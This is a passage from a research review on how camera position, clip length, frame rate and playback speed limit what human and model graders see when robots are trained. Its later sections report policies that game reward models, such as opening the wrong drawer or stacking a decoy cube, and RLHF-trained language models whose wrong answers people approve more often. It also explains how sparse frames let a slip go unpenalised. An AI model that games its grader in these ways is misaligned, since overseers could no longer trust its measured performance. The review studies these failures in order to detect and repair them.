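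Missing evidence can also make a grader too harsh. In one successful attempt, the robot put the object down outside the wrist camera's view, and most graders gave far less credit than they did from the front view. Training on grades from that wrist camera would favour a robot that wasted time moving its work into view, which is the overjustification described in the previous section.

### When extra cameras help

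The obvious remedy is to give the grader more views. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) compared two versions of its reward model on whether a robot had completed a task. The single-view version was right 83.9% of the time and the multi-view version 92.8%. The paper also reports that two older single-view graders were right less than 40% of the time, and attributes this primarily to single-view models losing track of objects during occlusion. But its own single-view version was more than twice as accurate as those graders, so having only one view can't be the main reason they did worse.

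In RRM-Bench-1K, extra cameras helped some graders and not others. The table gives Macro-F1 for the same videos with one view and with the other cameras added. The row for GPT-6.1 Sol covers a smaller set of 205 clips.

| Grader | One view | Several views |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine 3B | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4B | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.541 | 0.524 |
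| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two moments | 0.635 | 0.727 |

Robo-Dopamine and SOLE-R1 take each camera's view as a separate input, while Flora-Rewarder takes the views tiled into one picture. All the Robo-Dopamine and SOLE-R1 models did better with a poor main view plus two other synchronised views than with a sufficient view alone, because the other two cameras showed what the main one hid.

Part of the improvement has other causes. Robo-Dopamine is designed to take three pictures, but in the single-view test it received the same picture three times, so its low score partly reflects a use it wasn't designed for. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.086 even on clips where every view was already sufficient, so more pictures evidently help it for reasons besides revealing hidden facts. The order of the cameras also mattered. When Liang and colleagues swapped which camera filled the main input, all seven graders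 they tested changed their answers more often than when given the same input twice.

Averaging the scores from two cameras produced modest gains in smaller experiments. *AnyviewMeter* (2026) trained a reward model on three real tasks, with one fixed camera and one on the wrist. The model's rank agreement with the correct order was about 0.85 from either camera alone and 0.87 from the average. *Grounded World Model* (2026) scores possible robot movements before carrying them out. On its real robot, one camera position led to 36 successes in 40 trials and the other to 34. That difference could easily be chance, although the paper calls the choice of camera "a first-order factor". Averaging the two views did correct the weaker view's error in choosing objects.

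Averaging scores across cameras can reward a robot for faking success even when one camera exposes the fake. If a grader gives a hovering hand 0.8 from the front camera and zero from the side camera, which shows that the hand is empty, the average is still 0.4. A robot whose real attempts succeed 30% of the time would therefore gain by hovering. A grader that relied on whichever camera settled the question would give the hovering hand zero.

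### Telling a grader which view to trust

Some developers tell an automatic grader which camera views to use for judging success. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests robot policies inside a model that generates video of what the robot would see. A vision-language model grades the generated video from two fixed views and a wrist view. Its prompt instructs it to judge success from the fixed views ("Do NOT use the wrist view to infer task success") and to use the wrist view only to spot errors in the generated video, such as an object vanishing.

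Under this rule, the ranking of policies correlated at 0.970 with their ranking in real-world tests. When Jeon and colleagues told the grader to treat all three views equally, the correlation fell to 0.862. With only eight policies, a few changes in rank are enough to produce that drop. The wrist view was also unreliable here because the video generator made more mistakes in it. With real footage, a wrist camera might give the best view of a grasp.

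Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Wrist-Camera Video Diffusion as Generalizable Robot Policies*, also have a model grade generated video, in this case from two wrist cameras. They tell the grader that an object may leave one camera's view without having disappeared, and instruct it: "Do not infer success from hidden or imagined events." The grader must give every video a score from 1 to 5. If neither camera shows any relevant work, the score must be 1, the same as for a robot that never attempted the task. This guards against false success but penalises real work done out of sight. Liu and colleagues did not test the grader without these instructions, so their effect is unknown.

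### How camera position changes people's judgments

Most of the controlled experiments on people come from policing and the courts, where footage can determine whether someone goes to trial. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments with 2,119 participants in total. Each compared footage from a body camera with footage from a camera that filmed the wearer from outside, as a police car's dashboard camera does.

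In one experiment, 250 people watched videos of three real police incidents. Those who saw body-camera footage rated the officers' actions as less intentional than the other viewers did, averaging 5.10 against 5.61 on a seven-point scale. The effect size d, the difference in averages divided by the typical spread of answers, was 0.43. The effect was larger for blame (0.63) and recommended punishment (0.76). In two further experiments, cameras filmed a staged collision between two people from both camera positions at the same time, and the effects on judged intent were 0.41 and 0.29. Pooling all eight experiments gave a correlation of 0.30 between camera type and judged intent, equivalent to a d of about 0.6.

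Turner and colleagues attribute part of the effect to how much of the person's body the camera shows. They filmed actors doing obviously deliberate things, such as kicking over a trash can. Viewers rated intent at 6.40 from the outside camera but only 4.97 from a body camera that showed none of the actor's body. When the body camera showed the actor's arms or feet, the rating returned to 6.46. Because the actions were deliberate, the lower rating was also less accurate. In a later experiment, adding the actor's name and photograph did not restore the ratings. Asking viewers to imagine the officer's point of view made no difference either, which is evidence against the idea that body cameras lower ratings of intent by creating sympathy.

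In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury duty decided whether to indict an officer. All of them read a police report, and some also watched a video. For assault, 49% of those who saw body-camera footage would indict, against 71% of those who saw dashboard footage and 73% of those who only read the report. Yet those who only read the report had given the lowest ratings of intent, so judged intent alone can't explain the decisions. Turner and colleagues say they did not expect this. The first study in *Look there! The effect of perspective, attention, and instructions*, by Jones, Crozier and Strange, is consistent with the finding that body-camera footage lowers judgments of intent.

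In *Videotaped Confessions*, Lassiter and Irvine (1986) showed students a confession filmed from different positions. The students thought the police had used the least coercion when the camera faced the suspect and the most when it faced the detective.

Lassiter, Geers and colleagues (2002), in *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, repeated the comparison in a realistic mock trial lasting several hours. Actors re-enacted a real confession while several cameras filmed it at once. Of 205 mock jurors, 31% voted guilty when the camera faced the suspect and 15% when it showed suspect and detective equally. That doubling corresponds to an effect size (w) of only 0.19, where 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium.

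The judge warned some jurors not to let the camera angle influence them, but the warning had no statistically detectable effect. The guilty rates were 25% and 20% when the warning came before the confession, and 23% and zero when it came afterwards. Each of these groups had only 15 to 22 people, so the experiment could have missed a partial benefit. *Camera perspective bias in videotaped confessions* (2006) reports three further experiments supporting the view that the bias arises in perception rather than in later reasoning. If so, an instruction to reason more carefully may come too late to prevent it.

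In a second trial with 42 jurors, the guilty rate was 35 percentage points lower when the camera faced the detective than when it showed both people equally, a large effect (h = 0.92). But the jurors deliberated in groups before voting, so their votes were not independent and the analysis understates the uncertainty. Lassiter and colleagues also cite a study based on a confession now known to be false, in which jurors judged most accurately when the camera faced the interrogator.

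Judging intent or coercion is different from judging whether a robot has grasped a ball, but these studies show that a camera's position can affect people's judgments even when it hides nothing they would think to ask for. A camera aimed at a robot's arm might draw attention to the arm's movement and away from the object, though none of these experiments tested that.

Gymnastics judging is closer to grading a physical task because the quantity being judged can be measured. In an iron cross, a gymnast hangs from the rings with arms horizontal, and judges deduct points if the arms are angled up or down. A judge directly in front sees a 15-degree error as 15 degrees. A judge 45 degrees to the side sees it as 21 degrees because of perspective, and has to correct for the difference.

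In *Influence of angle of view on judges' evaluations of inverted cross*, 16 Greek judges rated photographs of eight gymnasts performing the inverted cross, taken from 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The viewing angle affected how close their estimates were to the true error. Their estimates were most consistent at 45 degrees, but the angle that gives the most consistent judgments may not be the most accurate one. In *Judging the cross on rings*, 40 gymnastics judges and 40 laypeople estimated arm angles from photographs taken simultaneously from different positions, and the judges did much better. Practice may therefore help people allow for a camera's position, which is a reason for caution about having untrained crowdworkers grade robots from a single view.

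## What do clip length, playback speed, frame rate and resolution hide?

A photograph is enough to judge a gymnast's iron cross because the gymnast holds still. Most robot tasks unfold over time, so the grade also depends on when the recording starts and stops, its frame rate, its resolution and its playback speed.

### Where the clip starts and stops

The graders who trained the 2017 robots compared clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that with very short clips, graders needed a while just to understand the situation, and that with longer ones, their answering time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The team tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun, so that graders could understand the situation without watching more than they needed to.

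Longer clips were significantly more helpful than shorter ones, though significantly less helpful per frame. In Atari games, the team often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context than single frames. The system never learned to beat the first level of Qbert from human feedback, and the team suggests that the short clips, which lasted 1.7 seconds, may have been too confusing. When a program instead compared clips using the game's real score, the system eventually played Qbert nearly as well as one trained directly on the score, which supports that explanation.

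Cutting the start of a clip can hide what caused the scene the grader sees. If a clip opens with a cube already on a block, the grader can't tell whether the robot put it there. Cutting the end can hide a later failure. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a RoboArena recording in which a robot lifts a banana, which then falls beside the empty plate. In another, a robot puts one shoe in a box but drops the second outside it. If either recording had stopped just before the fall, it would have shown a robot making good progress. RRM-Bench-1K, described in the previous section, avoids this by keeping every attempt whole, including any later loss of progress.

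People can't reliably fill in what a cut removes. In *Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV* (Jarrett, 2010), 12 experienced security-camera operators watched 24 real 15-second clips, half of which ended just before a crime. The operators identified those clips with 55.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did no better than people without experience. A loose grip is probably easier to read than a stranger's intentions, but a grader who sees only the grip still has to predict what happens next.

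Some training methods end an attempt as soon as it looks successful. According to Luo and colleagues, the published recipe for training robots with the reward model Robometer ends an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. It also penalizes the policy for every step, which encourages it to reach that threshold quickly. This training doesn't reward the policy for keeping hold of the object afterwards, because the attempt has already ended.

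### The cost of longer clips

Longer clips take more time to grade. At four seconds per comparison, a grader can make 900 comparisons in an hour. If each clip lasted a minute, watching both clips in a pair would take two minutes, which would limit the grader to 30 comparisons an hour.

People may also agree less about long clips. *RoboGaze* (2026) tests automatic graders on 914 clips of robots at work, lasting 4.9 to 148.9 seconds, all made by video generators rather than recorded from real attempts. Two trained annotators independently marked every visible failure in each clip, including physical impossibilities such as a hand passing through a cup.

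The study measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of clips on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportions of answers but assigned them to clips at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In this benchmark, 77% of the clips contain a failure. Two people who each randomly answered "failure" 77% of the time would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65% of clips. The overall κ of 0.74 therefore corresponds to agreement on roughly 91% of clips.

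| Clip length | Clips | κ for whether a failure occurred | Overlap in when it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 s | 619 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 15–40 s | 165 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 40–80 s | 95 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Over 80 s | 35 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The last column gives the time that both annotators marked as part of a failure, divided by the time that either of them marked.

Length may not be the only reason for the decline. The sources with two-armed robots have the longest clips, and their tasks may be harder to judge. Longer clips are also more likely to contain a failure, and κ falls as failures become more common, even if annotators disagree no more often. If 90% of clips contained a failure, the same 91% agreement would give a κ of only 0.50. The overlap figures also fall, and they don't have this problem.

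The annotators watched each clip more than once, then reviewed suspected failures at reduced speed. One pass took about 24 times the clip's running time. Clips longer than 40 seconds made up 14% of the benchmark but took nearly half of the labelling time. Judging only success or failure would be much quicker, but a developer who wants to know whether the banana stays on the plate would still have to pay someone to keep watching.

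### What falls between the frames

A video is a series of still pictures, and a grader can miss anything that happens between two of them. Suppose an event lasts d seconds and the grader receives one frame every T seconds. If d is at least T, some frame must fall within the event. If d is shorter, and the event is equally likely to start at any point between two frames, a frame catches it with probability d/T. The chance of missing it is therefore

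P(missed) = 1 − d/T

If a video is sampled once a second, a slip that lasts 0.3 seconds will be missed 70% of the time. If a frame catches the slip, a single picture of an object halfway out of the gripper may not show which way the object is moving. An event must last at least two sampling intervals, or two seconds in this case, to be certain to appear in two frames.

People watching ordinary video rarely face this problem. Cameras that supply video evidence in court cases often record at 18, 15, 10 or even 5 frames per second, according to SC Lawyers Weekly (2026). Even at five frames per second, a 0.3-second slip appears in at least one frame.

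Automatic graders usually receive far fewer frames, partly because processing each frame takes a lot of computation. According to documentation quoted by Anand, Google's Gemini models use 258 tokens for each frame, tokens being the units in which such models take in data. At that rate, a 30-second attempt uses about 7,700 tokens at one frame per second and 232,000 at 30 frames per second. Sampling at one frame per second may lose the details of fast action, according to the same documentation. One frame per second was still the default for fixed-rate sampling in September 2026, when, according to tbreak (2026), Google added a mode in which several Gemini models choose which parts of a video to watch and at what speed.

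Specialised graders often receive a fixed number of frames, however long the attempt lasts. Robometer receives eight in Luo and colleagues' experiments. The grader in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) takes ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other cameras. The success detector in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses five. The table applies the formula to a 30-second attempt, assuming evenly spaced frames from the first moment to the last. The 1.4-second event is as long as the median failure in RoboGaze's benchmark.

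| Frames | Example | Gap between frames | 0.3 s slip missed | 1.4 s event missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra in Chen's tests | 10 s | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | 7.5 s | 96% | 81% |
| 8 | Robometer | 4.3 s | 93% | 67% |
| 10 | RoboJev | 3.3 s | 91% | 58% |
| 16 | GPT-5.5 in *RoboGaze* | 2 s | 85% | 30% |

RoboGaze's measurements are close to what the formula predicts. In clips longer than 40 seconds, 68% of the marked failures fell entirely between two consecutive frames when 16 evenly spaced frames were sampled. The formula gives a 65% chance of this for a 1.4-second event in a one-minute clip.

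Some graders sample frames more densely. The reward model in *SARM* (2025) receives the first image of an attempt and eight more taken one second apart, so it covers about eight seconds at a time. The RoboGaze grader divides a clip into four-second windows and takes 16 frames from each, or four per second. Doubling the window to eight seconds without adding frames lowered its score for describing failures from 57.3 to 54.8 out of 100. Doubling the frames as well raised the score to 57.0.

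These differences are small given how much happens between the frames, and other results are similar. Chen measured how often a grader scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would give 50%. On robots and laboratories new to it, RoboJev scored 89% with its usual frames and 78% with only the last one. The model it was built from scored 88% with four frames and 90% with ten, though the prompt wording also changed. More frames can even make results worse. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, policies trained with the five-frame detector did better than those trained with a detector that received the full video or only the final frame.

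A few frames probably work this well because most of these tasks leave a lasting result. If a banana falls on the table and stays there, the final frame shows it. Sparse frames are much worse for catching events that leave no trace, such as an arm striking a shelf on its way to the plate or a person briefly steadying the object. If a test checks only whether the banana ended up on the plate, a grader that misses these events is not marked wrong.

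Sparse sampling also weakens the training signal. If a grader samples one frame a second and deducts one point for each slip it sees, it deducts only 0.3 points on average for a 0.3-second slip. This average assumes that the timing of the slip is unrelated to the timing of the frames. But if every attempt lasts equally long and the frames are evenly spaced, the frames fall at the same moments in each attempt. A policy that happens to slip between those moments is never penalised, and training favours it over one that slips during a frame.

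Frame rate matters for human viewers as well. *Perceptual Study of the Impact of Varying Frame Rate on Motion Imagery* (Fenimore, Irvine and colleagues, 2006) tested how well people detect moving targets in synthetic video. Faster targets were harder to detect than slower ones at one frame per second but easier at 30, presumably because smooth motion draws the eye. Moderately lowering the frame rate reduced quality only slightly, which suggests that people mainly need enough frames to see the motion, rather than full-rate video.

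### Details smaller than a pixel

If a picture 1,280 pixels wide covers a scene 2 m across, each pixel covers about 1.6 mm. If a lid is 1 mm out of place, its edge shifts by less than two-thirds of a pixel. With strong contrast, the shift may still show as a slight change of shade, but noise or compression can easily erase it. More than a third of RoboGaze's clips are 640 pixels wide, and at that width the shift is about a third of a pixel. If the camera covered just 20 cm at the higher resolution, the shift would span more than six pixels, but most of the scene would be out of view.

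No experiment appears to have shown human or model graders the same robot attempts at different resolutions or compression levels, so it is unknown how much detail a grader needs for a given task. Chen resized and recompressed some of RoboJev's training images, but did so to vary the training data, not to test what poor footage hides.

The closest research is on police footage. In a report on reviewing security video, Hillstrom, Hope and Nee (2008) warn that visual noise, poor resolution and very low frame rates make identification worse, though other factors may matter as much. For a thesis, Tsifouti varied video compression in three tasks: people recognising faces, software recognising faces, and software detecting people. A face can remain recognisable in a picture too coarse to show whether a plug is fully in its socket, so thresholds from that work would not apply to grading such a task.

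RoboGaze's annotators recorded lighting, resolution or contrast as too poor to judge for 33 of the 1,847 events they marked. They marked blur 67 times. Chen had one person label 200 robot videos from public collections, and 65 of them didn't show clearly whether the robot had succeeded. That count doesn't separate poor picture quality from bad camera angles or early cuts. Chen left these 65 out of the accuracy figures, so RoboJev's 93% on that collection applies only to the videos that a person could judge.

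### Playback speed

Slow motion gives viewers more time to examine each frame without adding any information. It can also change how they interpret what they see.

In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) showed 88 elite referees 60 tackles from international football matches. Each referee saw half the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed, watched each clip once, and had ten seconds to choose no card, a yellow card (a caution) or a red card (sending the player off). The slow clips showed the same action, so they lasted 12.3 seconds on average instead of 3.1.

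The referees matched an expert panel's verdict 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% at normal speed, a difference that could easily be chance. But the odds that they chose a more severe punishment were about 2.5 times as high in slow motion. For a typical referee, the fitted model implies that slow motion raises the chance of a red card from about 6% to 13% when the panel thought the tackle deserved a yellow card, and from 41% to 63% when the panel thought it deserved a red. Slow motion therefore corrected some lenient decisions and made others too harsh, which is how overall accuracy could stay almost the same.

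One explanation is that slow motion makes an action look more deliberate. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and broadcasts of violent contact in American football. Viewers of the slow version judged the actions more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. According to Spitz and colleagues' summary of the murder experiment, the odds of a unanimous first-degree murder verdict were four times as high among juries that saw only slow motion.

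The jury figure could reflect a smaller effect on each viewer than it suggests. If 12 jurors decided independently, raising each one's chance of convicting by about 12%, say from 80% to 90%, would make a unanimous conviction four times as likely. The bias is still hard to remove. According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, it persisted even when viewers knew how much time had really passed. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Bownds (2016), *Slow motion increases perceived intent*, adds that in four further experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

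A later study, *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* (Mather and Breivik, 2020), did not find the same bias in football officials. Eighty elite English officials judged 60 incidents, watching each one twice. They called the contact deliberate 53.8% of the time when both viewings were in slow motion and 56.3% when both were at normal speed, a difference that could be due to chance. Slow motion made red-card incidents look more severe and yellow-card incidents less severe, which sharpened the distinction between them. Mather and Breivik also point out that the 2016 paper's sports experiment used a single clip and non-expert viewers.

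The two football studies differ in how much play they showed in slow motion. Every clip in Mather and Breivik's experiment lasted six seconds, so the normal-speed version showed six seconds of play and the slow version showed only 1.5, without the build-up and aftermath. Referees in the 2018 study saw the same action at both speeds. Mather and Breivik chose their format because it resembles what officials see in real reviews, but it means their comparison mixes the effect of speed with the effect of a shorter excerpt.

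The rules for video review in football account for a possible bias by recommending slow motion for facts, such as where contact occurred, and normal speed for judging the intensity of an offence. An earlier experiment that Spitz and colleagues describe gives some support for this division. Slow motion helped referees decide whether a foul had occurred, especially when several players were jostling at a corner kick, but it did not improve their choice of card.

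None of these experiments involved robots, and graders of robots seldom have to judge intent. They more often have to judge whether a gripper touched a cup and how hard it hit. Slow motion should make contact easier to see, but it might distort the grader's judgment of force. Graders may also have to judge whether the robot caused an object to move. The psychologist Albert Michotte found that when one shape moves up to another and the second moves off, people see the first as launching the second, but at much lower speeds they see two independent movements. If that holds for robot video, a grader watching in slow motion might be less inclined to blame an arm for knocking over a cup.

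## Have trained policies exploited their graders' mistakes?

To show that a policy has exploited a grader's mistake, researchers need a record of what really happened, kept from the grader, and must count how often the mistake occurs before and after training. They also need comparison runs in which the reward is based on what really happened, because some errors may become more common as a robot learns to move more purposefully, whatever its reward.

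In CRITICHACK, Luo and colleagues trained robot policies against automatic graders while a simulator tracked the position of every object.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. It succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. If it fails at that and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt is a wrong-drawer failure. The grader, a reward model called Robometer, receives the instruction and eight frames from a camera the robot doesn't use, but none of the simulator's measurements.

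The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. Luo and colleagues gave it 5,040 practice attempts, using Robometer's estimate of the probability of success as the reward, and repeated the training five times. On average, the success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. In five comparison runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened. The success rate rose by 13.9 points in those runs, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The task, starting policy and training method were the same in both sets of runs, so Robometer's scores must have caused the extra wrong-drawer failures.

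Luo and colleagues then ran several of the trained policies on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. The table shows the percentage of attempts that ended each way, based on 120 trials per row for the real robot.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
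| True drawer opening | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |

On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures were 14.2 points more common after training on Robometer than after training on ground truth. The 95% confidence interval is about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

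The grading camera had a full view of the wrong drawer, so these policies exploited a mistake of judgment, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a camera angle is missing. Luo and colleagues found the mistake by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. Robometer's scores fell almost to zero when the instruction was "pick up the cup", but when it was "open the top drawer", Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle drawer. It could evidently recognise that a drawer had been opened, but not which drawer the instruction referred to.

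### Why the usual checks passed

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures, and that real success rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. For the starting policy's attempts it was 0.850, where guessing would give 0.5. But of the 424 failures, only 72 involved the wrong drawer. Most of the other 352 made little progress of any kind, and Robometer scored successes above them 91.4% of the time. It scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 53.9% of the time. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

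(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Real success rose because the reweighting formula makes a behaviour more common under gentle training if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Training therefore made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common, and attempts that achieved nothing less common. In runs from a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had first failed in some other way, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

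Stronger selection can make real success fall, which a developer would be more likely to notice. The robot's policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into movements. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

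Robometer's published training recipe, which ends an attempt as soon as it looks successful, did not prevent the problem. In the noise-pattern experiments, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed its success test, compared with 73% of real successes. Training the full policy on the recipe's reward raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 11.1 percentage points and the success rate by 5.7.

### A prediction made before training

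The stacking experiments are stronger evidence for this explanation, because it is easy to find an explanation that fits results already known. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of a slightly different red nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there.

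Luo and colleagues predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common when the decoy was in the favoured position. In that arrangement, Robometer gave wrong stacks an average score of 0.67 and correct ones 0.55. Training on Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20% of attempts to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them. With the two cubes swapped, training on Robometer cut wrong stacks from 18% to zero, as predicted. The drop was the same in a third arrangement, which mixed in a blue decoy that Robometer easily distinguished from the target.

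For the third prediction, Luo and colleagues had to pool the scores for the two decoy colours, which required knowing that the policy made the same choice of position for both. If they had applied the formula to each colour separately, it would have wrongly predicted that the share of correct stacks would fall with the reddish decoy.

They turned the rule into a test that a developer can run before training:

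1. Run the starting policy 120 to 512 times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score the attempts with the reward model.
4. Expect trouble if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they can replace.

The test gave the right answer in all nine studies where it was tried, and in seven of them the prediction came before training. It can only find errors that the starting policy already makes and that the person labelling the attempts can see. If that person watches the same inadequate video as the reward model, they will label a hidden failure "success".

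### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues tried to remove the credit that policies were earning for moving objects the instruction didn't name. After each simulated attempt, they re-rendered the eight graded moments with every unnamed object back in its starting position. The robot and the named object stayed where they had been. Robometer then scored the new pictures with the original instruction. This required no labels and no changes to the reward model.

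Robometer's average score for the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while its average for successes barely changed. The drop confirms that Robometer had been responding to the wrong drawer's visible movement. Training on the altered pictures raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the true outcomes. On the real robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original pictures. The two groups succeeded about equally often. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

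Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back did not help, so the effect came from moving the objects back. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, made the policy worse. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of the 88 original successes.

The repair needs a simulator that can restore past moments, although the policies it produces can run on a real robot. It also removes only one kind of error. It would not have helped with the 2017 robot hand, because the object the hand failed to grasp was its target. Putting unnamed objects back hides any damage to them, so a robot that knocked over a cup on its way to the drawer might lose no reward.

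### Other mistakes that training can reinforce

Each of Luo and colleagues' tasks included a decoy that could be confused with the target, but graders also give too much credit on tasks without one. Tian and colleagues checked three automatic graders against RoboArena's human scores. The graders did best on pick-and-place tasks, ranked pairs of attempts correctly a little over 60% of the time on pouring and reorienting objects, and did little better than chance on tool use.

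Ranking errors can come from grading too harshly or too generously, so individual cases are better evidence of which way the graders erred. In one case, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three graders' scores kept rising. In another, a robot spilled nuts outside a plate, but the scores from two of the graders kept rising.

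Tian and colleagues attribute this to training data that consists mostly of successful attempts. When they gave one of the graders videos of real failures as examples, its rankings moved closer to those of the human evaluators. They did not train a policy using any of the three graders, so their results show errors that a policy could exploit, but not a policy exploiting them.

Similar errors have affected training elsewhere. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* trained a policy on a nut-assembly task using only a vision-language model's judgment of images as the reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model. The model gave full marks to a robot that finished with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of on it, and two out of five to a robot that successfully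 opened a drawer.

RoboReward has made such errors too. Luo and colleagues write that Liang and colleagues, who developed Robometer, showed that RoboReward gives high scores to attempts on the wrong object, and that these errors reinforced the wrong behaviour during online training. Liang and colleagues report that in their own policy-learning experiments, Robometer led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. But Luo and colleagues' policies exploited Robometer on the drawer task, so a reward model's good results on some tasks are weak evidence that it will do well on others.

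### When the graders are people

The main experiment on human graders used text instead of video. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models to answer reading questions and write programs, then asked people to judge the results. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per item and saw the passage, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per item and could run their own tests.

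After RLHF, people approved the models' work more often, but its accuracy barely changed. People approved 65.1% of wrong answers to the reading questions, up from 41.0%, and 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. A second reading experiment, with a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, gave a similar increase.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. Before training, wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, usually three to five. The programs had also become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

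Time limits can restrict a grader's view much as a short clip does. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had the evidence but only three minutes to read it, so they could check only a small part.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading experiments, the reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not have recognised a correct answer. The policy received so little of the passage that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it, so the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

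Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading experiments. They supplied the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's limited information was part of the design, but did not mention this in the 2024 paper.

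This seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The experiment is still relevant to the question of limited views, because the reward model graded answers without the passage, which held the decisive evidence, and the policy trained on its scores became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. But the missing passage cannot fully explain the result. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall, so they no longer counted the result as reward hacking. Their definition requires accuracy to fall as the reward rises, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rose while accuracy did not.

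The programming result is less clear because the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that people found hard to check. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment without those limits.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase on the baseline. Unverified claims, empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements also became more common when the model was tested as a shopping assistant. These findings are consistent with the concern that policies exploit graders' mistakes, but they don't replicate the 2024 result, because higher satisfaction is different from approving a wrong answer.

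### Has a policy exploited a missing view?

The 2017 robot hand is still the best-known candidate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, and attributes the behavior to graders who saw the scene from a single perspective. Even this case is open to dispute, since Lang and colleagues treat it as a misinterpretation of what the video showed.

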